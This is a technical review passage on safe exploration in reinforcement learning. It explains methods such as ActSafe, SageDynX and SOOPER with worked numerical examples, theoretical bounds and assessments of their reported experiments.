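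Suppose a rover moves one metre per step and overturns on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. The designer knows the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If the rover measures a slope of 12 degrees, everything within 3.6 metres must be safe, so it may drive 3 metres in any direction. If it then measures 20 degrees, it may go 2 metres further. Had the designer assumed a more cautious limit of 10 degrees per metre, the rover could have driven only 1 metre after the first measurement. With a Gaussian process instead of a fixed limit, the rover's safety would be highly probable rather than certain.

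The method also has to check that the rover can return. A rover can roll into a crater without crossing a slope steeper than 30 degrees and still be unable to climb out.

Suppose the goal is 50 metres away. About 7,850 one-metre squares lie within that distance, and a rover that maps the whole safe region before heading for the goal has to certify all the safe ones. A strip 3 metres wide from the rover to the goal contains only 150 squares, so goal-directed exploration needs to certify about one fiftieth as much ground if the strip is safe. If a ridge blocks the strip, the rover has to search more widely, and in the worst case it maps the whole safe region. The possible reduction grows with more state variables, because the volume of the region increases exponentially with their number while a route through it remains a line.

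### Unknown transitions

Bıyık and colleagues studied agents that do not know where an untried action leads. Their method starts with an initial safe set in which the agent already knows how to get from any state to any other. It also needs two constants, L_s and L_a, which limit how much the outcome can change:

distance between outcomes ≤ L_s · (distance between states) + L_a · (distance between actions).

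Each observed transition restricts the possible outcomes of similar actions in nearby states. The method adds a state to the safe set if some action there can lead only to states already in the set, so the agent can return to the initial state from any state in the set.

One of their two simulated tasks, Muddy Jumper, shows how far this reasoning can extend the safe set without new data. A robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm within 3 units of the origin, and beyond that the mud gets thicker until, at 9 units, the robot can no longer move. The initial safe set is the firm ground, and L_s is 3. A jump of −3 from position 3 is known to land at 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 × 1 = 3 units of 0, which is on firm ground, so every position up to 4 is safe. A landing anywhere up to 4 is now acceptable, which makes positions up to 4.33 safe. Repeating this step with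 the same jump extends the safe set no further than 4.5. A jump of −3 from there would actually land at 2.25, but L_s allows for a landing as far out as 4.5.

To get further, the robot has to go into the mud and observe the result. If the designer had set L_s to 6, the growth without new data would have stopped at 3.6. Bıyık and colleagues note that unnecessarily large constants keep the method safe but make it less efficient. In this respect, a loose bound on the model has the same effect as a wide uncertainty set.

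The agent also has to travel to the places where it can learn something. The method scores each untried safe action by the expected reduction in uncertainty, divided by the number of steps needed to reach and try it. Steps along known transitions provide no new information, so if the best untried action is nine known steps away, the agent takes ten steps to make one observation.

In the second task, Hilly Jumper, the robot makes short jumps on ground that slopes towards the centre, and it gets stuck if it goes too far up the steep outer slopes. Bıyık and colleagues compared two agents that chose actions at random, one from all actions and the other only from those it could show to be safe. The unrestricted agent did not get stuck, and it enlarged the known safe set faster, so the safety check slowed exploration without preventing an accident. Most of this slowdown must come from incomplete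 knowledge, because a check that used the true transitions would rarely have blocked an agent that was so unlikely to leave the safe set. On Muddy Jumper, where a single jump can cover 12 units, the unrestricted agent reached an unsafe state after only a few actions.

Choosing actions by expected reduction in uncertainty worked best in both tasks. An agent that always aimed for the largest immediate growth of the safe set did well at first and then got stuck. On Hilly Jumper the true safe set runs from −6.6 to 6.6, but this agent's own set grew to cover only −6.2 to 1.7. The agent stayed near the far edge from about the 220th action to the 2,000th. No method found the whole safe set within 600 actions.

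The true safe set shows how much the agent could have certified with exact transitions, so comparing against it partly serves as a comparison with a true model. But the tasks have no reward, so the safe states the agent did not certify cannot be converted into lost return. Bıyık and colleagues also did not vary L_s, which would have tested different levels of assumed model error.

Both tasks have a single state variable. The method extrapolates only as far as its two constants allow, so it has to explore the whole boundary of the safe set, and the size of that boundary grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a box-shaped region has about 400 boundary points for two variables and 120 billion for six.

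### ActSafe: explore first, then earn

A statistical model can generalise further from the same data. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses one to enlarge a set of safe policies instead of a set of states. It assumes at least one policy known to be safe, known reward and cost functions, normally distributed noise, and a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be. The expected cost over an episode of T steps must stay within a budget d.

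After each episode, the learner keeps every model that fits within the error bars of its data. It permits a new policy π if it already permits some policy π′ for which

highest plausible cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

The costs of the two policies can differ by at most D, which grows with the difference between their actions. With a budget of 25 and a highest plausible cost of 20 for π′, the learner may try policies with a D of at most 5. If more data reduce the highest plausible cost to 15, it may try policies with a D of up to 10, even though it has learned nothing directly about those policies.

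In the first phase, ActSafe ignores the reward and repeatedly chooses the permitted policy whose path has the greatest total uncertainty. Only in the second phase does it maximise reward. SWEET divides its work in a similar way for tasks with finitely many states. The theorem for ActSafe gives a sufficient length n for the first phase, apart from constants:

n / (Γβ⁴) ≥ (m + 1)T⁶/ε².

Here Γ is the most information that n episodes can provide about the dynamics, β sets the width of the error bars, and m is the number of times the safe set has to expand. With high probability, every episode is safe, and the final policy is within ε of the best one that m expansions can reach. A better policy may exist in a separate safe region that the agent could reach only through unsafe ones. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64, and for episodes of 100 steps the factor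 T⁶ alone is a trillion. The theorem proves that the first phase ends, but it does not help predict how long that phase takes in practice.

As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe close to the theory on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole. It explored for ten episodes, then used its model to plan how to swing the pole upright. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration. A variant that planned with the model's average prediction and ignored its uncertainty broke the limits but reached a higher reward, as did OPAX, an exploration method without a safety constraint.

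As and colleagues attribute the lower reward to pessimism. The variant is a useful control because it removes only the allowance for model error. But the comparison may overstate the effect of pessimism, because a policy can earn more simply by exceeding the limit, as in the one-step example with b = 0.8. They did not run ActSafe with the exact dynamics, which would have shown how much of the remaining loss came from the limit.

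On a harder task, the constraint seems to have sped up exploration. A cart had to swing up a pole while staying near the centre of its track, and the agent received a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was centred. ActSafe explored for a million steps before it began optimising for reward. OPAX had not learned the dynamics well enough after a million steps, but it could find the best policy after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached rewarding states sooner because it searched a much smaller region.

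This comparison uses the same kind of learned model for safe and unconstrained exploration, so it comes close to isolating the effect of the constraint. It does not give an exact speed-up, because OPAX may have needed only slightly more than a million steps and ActSafe fewer. The result also depends on the reward's position, which in this task was the centre of the safe region. A constraint would narrow the search less usefully if the best states were near the boundary.

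For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. An untrained network cannot predict danger, so they did not require any method in the comparison to be safe during its first 200,000 steps. That was 4% of the 5 million training steps on the robot tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. ActSafe then kept costs much lower than LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a model, but earned slightly less reward.

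In another experiment, training in a simulator replaced the initial unsafe steps. After 300,000 simulated steps, the agent moved to an environment with a different motor strength or floor damping. It did not always stay safe there without pessimism, but adding pessimism sometimes reduced its reward. As and colleagues see a trade-off between the accuracy of the simulator and the pessimism the agent needs. Measuring that trade-off would require testing several sizes of the same change, and they tested only one size of each.

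### Exploring only where it matters

ActSafe starts each episode from a reset, and its budget allows some cost on average. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) introduces SageDynX, which uses no resets and requires the limits to hold at every step, with high probability over the whole run. The paper assumes a known safe set in which a known controller can keep the system under every plausible model. The controller must be able to steer the system between any two states in this set. The paper also assumes a bound on the noise and a model that is already accurate inside the safe set.

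Exploration is harder here than for the rover, which could drive to the exact place it had to measure. An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot be sure of reaching an uncertain state. To solve this, Prajapat and colleagues require each plan to stay within the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a state where the dynamics are very uncertain. If the system follows that model, the agent reaches the uncertain state and learns from it. If the system goes somewhere else, the discrepancy reveals an error in the model.

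The second half of this argument depends on how quickly small errors grow. Let L be the factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step. Without noise, a model with an error of at most ε_c per step can be wrong after h steps by at most

ε_c · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

The table gives the largest deviation possible after 20 steps if no transition has an error above ε_c = 0.01. A larger deviation means that at least one transition had an error above ε_c. The last column shows how the bound on the number of planning rounds would change if the final deviation had to stay below 0.2. This bound is proportional to 1/ε_c², apart from slower-growing terms.

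| L | Largest deviation after 20 steps | Rounds in the bound, relative to L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 8 |
| 1.3 | 6.3 | about 1,000 |

The same model error has a far larger effect in a system that amplifies it. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon when L exceeds 1.

Their first algorithm continues until no safe plan can reach a sufficiently uncertain state. It maps the whole safe region it can reach, including parts that no good policy would visit. The second, SageDynX, compares an optimistic return with a pessimistic one before each exploration. The optimistic return is the highest that any plausible model allows, and the pessimistic return is the highest that the agent can guarantee. The algorithm stops exploring once the two returns are close enough.

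Suppose the optimistic return is 90 and the guaranteed return is 70. The agent looks for informative measurements, preferably near the path with the optimistic return of 90. It has no reason to visit a region where the return is at most 60 even under the most favourable model, however uncertain that region is. If further data bring the two returns to 84 and 82, and the tolerance is 3, the agent can stop with much of the safe region still unexplored. In the worst case it has to explore everything, so the method's theorem gives the same upper bound as exhaustive exploration.

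SageDynX also saves steps by replanning from the state where it has just made a measurement. It always keeps a safe route back to the safe set but seldom has to take it. If the informative states lie 15 steps outside the set, ten measurements take 300 steps when each is made on a separate trip, but about 40 when all are made on one trip, one step apart.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car and on a simulated drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, with ten random seeds for each. They compared it with two other methods. One used only its prior data. The other explored without regard to the task for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, and then tried to follow the path. In both tasks, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative. It deviated from the path at first while it gathered data, then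 came close to the best possible behaviour.

In these experiments, Prajapat and colleagues measured regret as the difference in position between the learner and an agent that knows the dynamics exactly. That agent keeps to the same safety limits, so the regret excludes any loss due to the limits and measures what the learner loses by not knowing the dynamics. The agent that did not learn failed, which shows that the initial model was too poor for the task.

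The tenfold advantage over two-stage exploration is less general. The experimenters fixed the length of the first stage, and a shorter one might have produced less regret. They report no results for an unconstrained learner, so the experiments do not show how much the limits slowed learning. They also do not report how the results change with the initial error.

### SOOPER: starting from a cautious policy

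SOOPER also explores while pursuing the task, but within a budget for expected cost like ActSafe's. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that performance can be arbitrarily bad in a phase that ignores the reward. SOOPER instead begins with a prior policy, which a designer can train in a simulator or from recorded data. The prior must meet the budget under every model the designer considers plausible. Its expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy, so that the agent can switch to it partway along the best route.

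At each step the agent may take its own action if

cost so far + pessimistic cost of this action, followed by the prior < d.

The agent may take its chosen action only if the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the further cost stays within the budget. Otherwise the prior policy acts. As in DOPE+, the pessimistic estimate includes an allowance for model error. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, the predicted further cost is 3 and the allowance is 4. The total is 11, so the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the allowance to 1, the total is 8, and the agent may take the same action. The action was equally safe both times, so the loss from using the prior policy the first time came entirely from uncertainty about the dynamics.

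The agent trains its own policy on episodes simulated with the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior would earn from there. If the prior would earn 30, but the agent could earn 45 on a safe route that never triggers the prior, the agent has a reason to find that route. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the agent gather data that enlarge the set of permitted policies.

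Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within budget in every one of N episodes and has a regret of at most the order of

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ again measures how much information the data can provide. The regret includes poor performance during exploration, which ActSafe's theorem leaves out. The average per episode is certain to shrink only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which requires quite regular dynamics. Even if Γ were as small as ln N, with all constants equal to 1, the bound on average regret would fall below 1 only after more than a billion episodes. The evidence that SOOPER learns quickly is therefore experimental.

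### How large was the shift, and what did it cost?

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the priors under altered dynamics and then let the agent continue on the true system. For the robots, they randomly varied physical properties while training the prior. The gear in the table is the factor that converts a motor command into force.

| System | What differed when the prior was trained |
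|---|---|
| Cart-pole | pole length by up to 0.1, gear by up to 1 |
| Walking robot | torso length by up to 0.1, gear by up to 5 |
| Humanoid | friction by up to 0.05, hip gears by up to 20 or 60 |
| Point robot | gears by up to 0.2 (driving) and 0.1 (turning) |
| Race car | equations without the forces between tyres and ground |

These ranges describe how varied the training was, not how far the true system was from the training conditions. The priors were also trained to be cautious, with a penalty wherever the randomly altered models disagreed about the next state. Wendl and colleagues say this pessimism makes the prior perform worse on the true dynamics. SOOPER met the budget in all five tasks. Its final return was roughly equal to or higher than that of every competitor that also met the budget, although all of them started from the same prior.

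The clearest figure for the lost return comes from a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior came from a simulator based on textbook mechanics. After training on the car with five random seeds, SOOPER achieved roughly twice the prior's return and stayed within the budget throughout, so the prior had achieved only about half the return that the agent could safely reach.

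That half cannot be attributed to the simulator's errors alone, because some of it may come from deliberate caution and some from ordinary learning that would have improved the policy even in a perfect simulator. A prior trained on the exact dynamics would help to separate these causes. No such prior exists for a real car, but one could have been trained for the simulated tasks. Running SOOPER on those tasks with the exact model would also have shown how much its allowance for uncertainty slowed learning. Wendl and colleagues made neither comparison. They show the recovery as learning curves and do not state how many steps the agents took to make up the lost return.

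The SOOPER experiment closest to a sweep of model error used three priors for a navigation task, each trained for a different gap between simulator and reality. The priors started with different returns, but SOOPER reached the best performance from all three without exceeding the budget. So in this task, a worse starting model delayed good performance but did not lower the final return. Because each prior had a level of caution suited to its gap, the experiment varied model error and caution together.

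The SOOPER experiments also tested random action noise that the priors had not been exposed to. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and errors of up to 0.25 were added to each one. SOOPER stayed safe at all six noise levels, and its final return did not drop. In the air-hockey experiment, return fell considerably as noise increased, so this robustness may depend on the task or on how cautious the prior already is. The SOOPER test measured only final return and the largest cost during training, so it does not show whether noise slowed learning.

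### What the prior contributes

The prior policy speeds up learning partly because it can already do some of the task. Wendl and colleagues tested this with a robot that had learned to reach a target of radius 0.3 and now had to reach one of radius 0.15. SOOPER learned the new task when it started from the prior policy, but failed to converge within 200 episodes when it learned a policy from scratch and used the prior only as a fallback. An agent that started from the prior but used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe and learned more slowly than SOOPER. That agent also used a different rule for when to intervene, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

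The agent also needs a reason to stop relying on the prior. In full SOOPER, the prior took over less often as training went on. Better data could account for some of this decline by making the check more permissive, but ending simulated episodes early also appears to matter. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and the race car, apparently because it had no signal that its actions were triggering the prior. The early endings therefore work much like the penalty for corrections in the quadrotor study.

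On the cart-pole, a larger allowance for uncertainty in the check made the agent meet the budget more reliably but lowered its returns somewhat.

A prior trained from data needs its own samples. Wendl and colleagues trained the prior for one simulated navigation task on 2 million recorded steps. For the real car, they used 25,000 steps, about ten minutes of driving, collected with the policy from the simulator. Starting from the real car's prior, SOOPER again improved its return within the budget, but its learning curve doesn't include those ten minutes.
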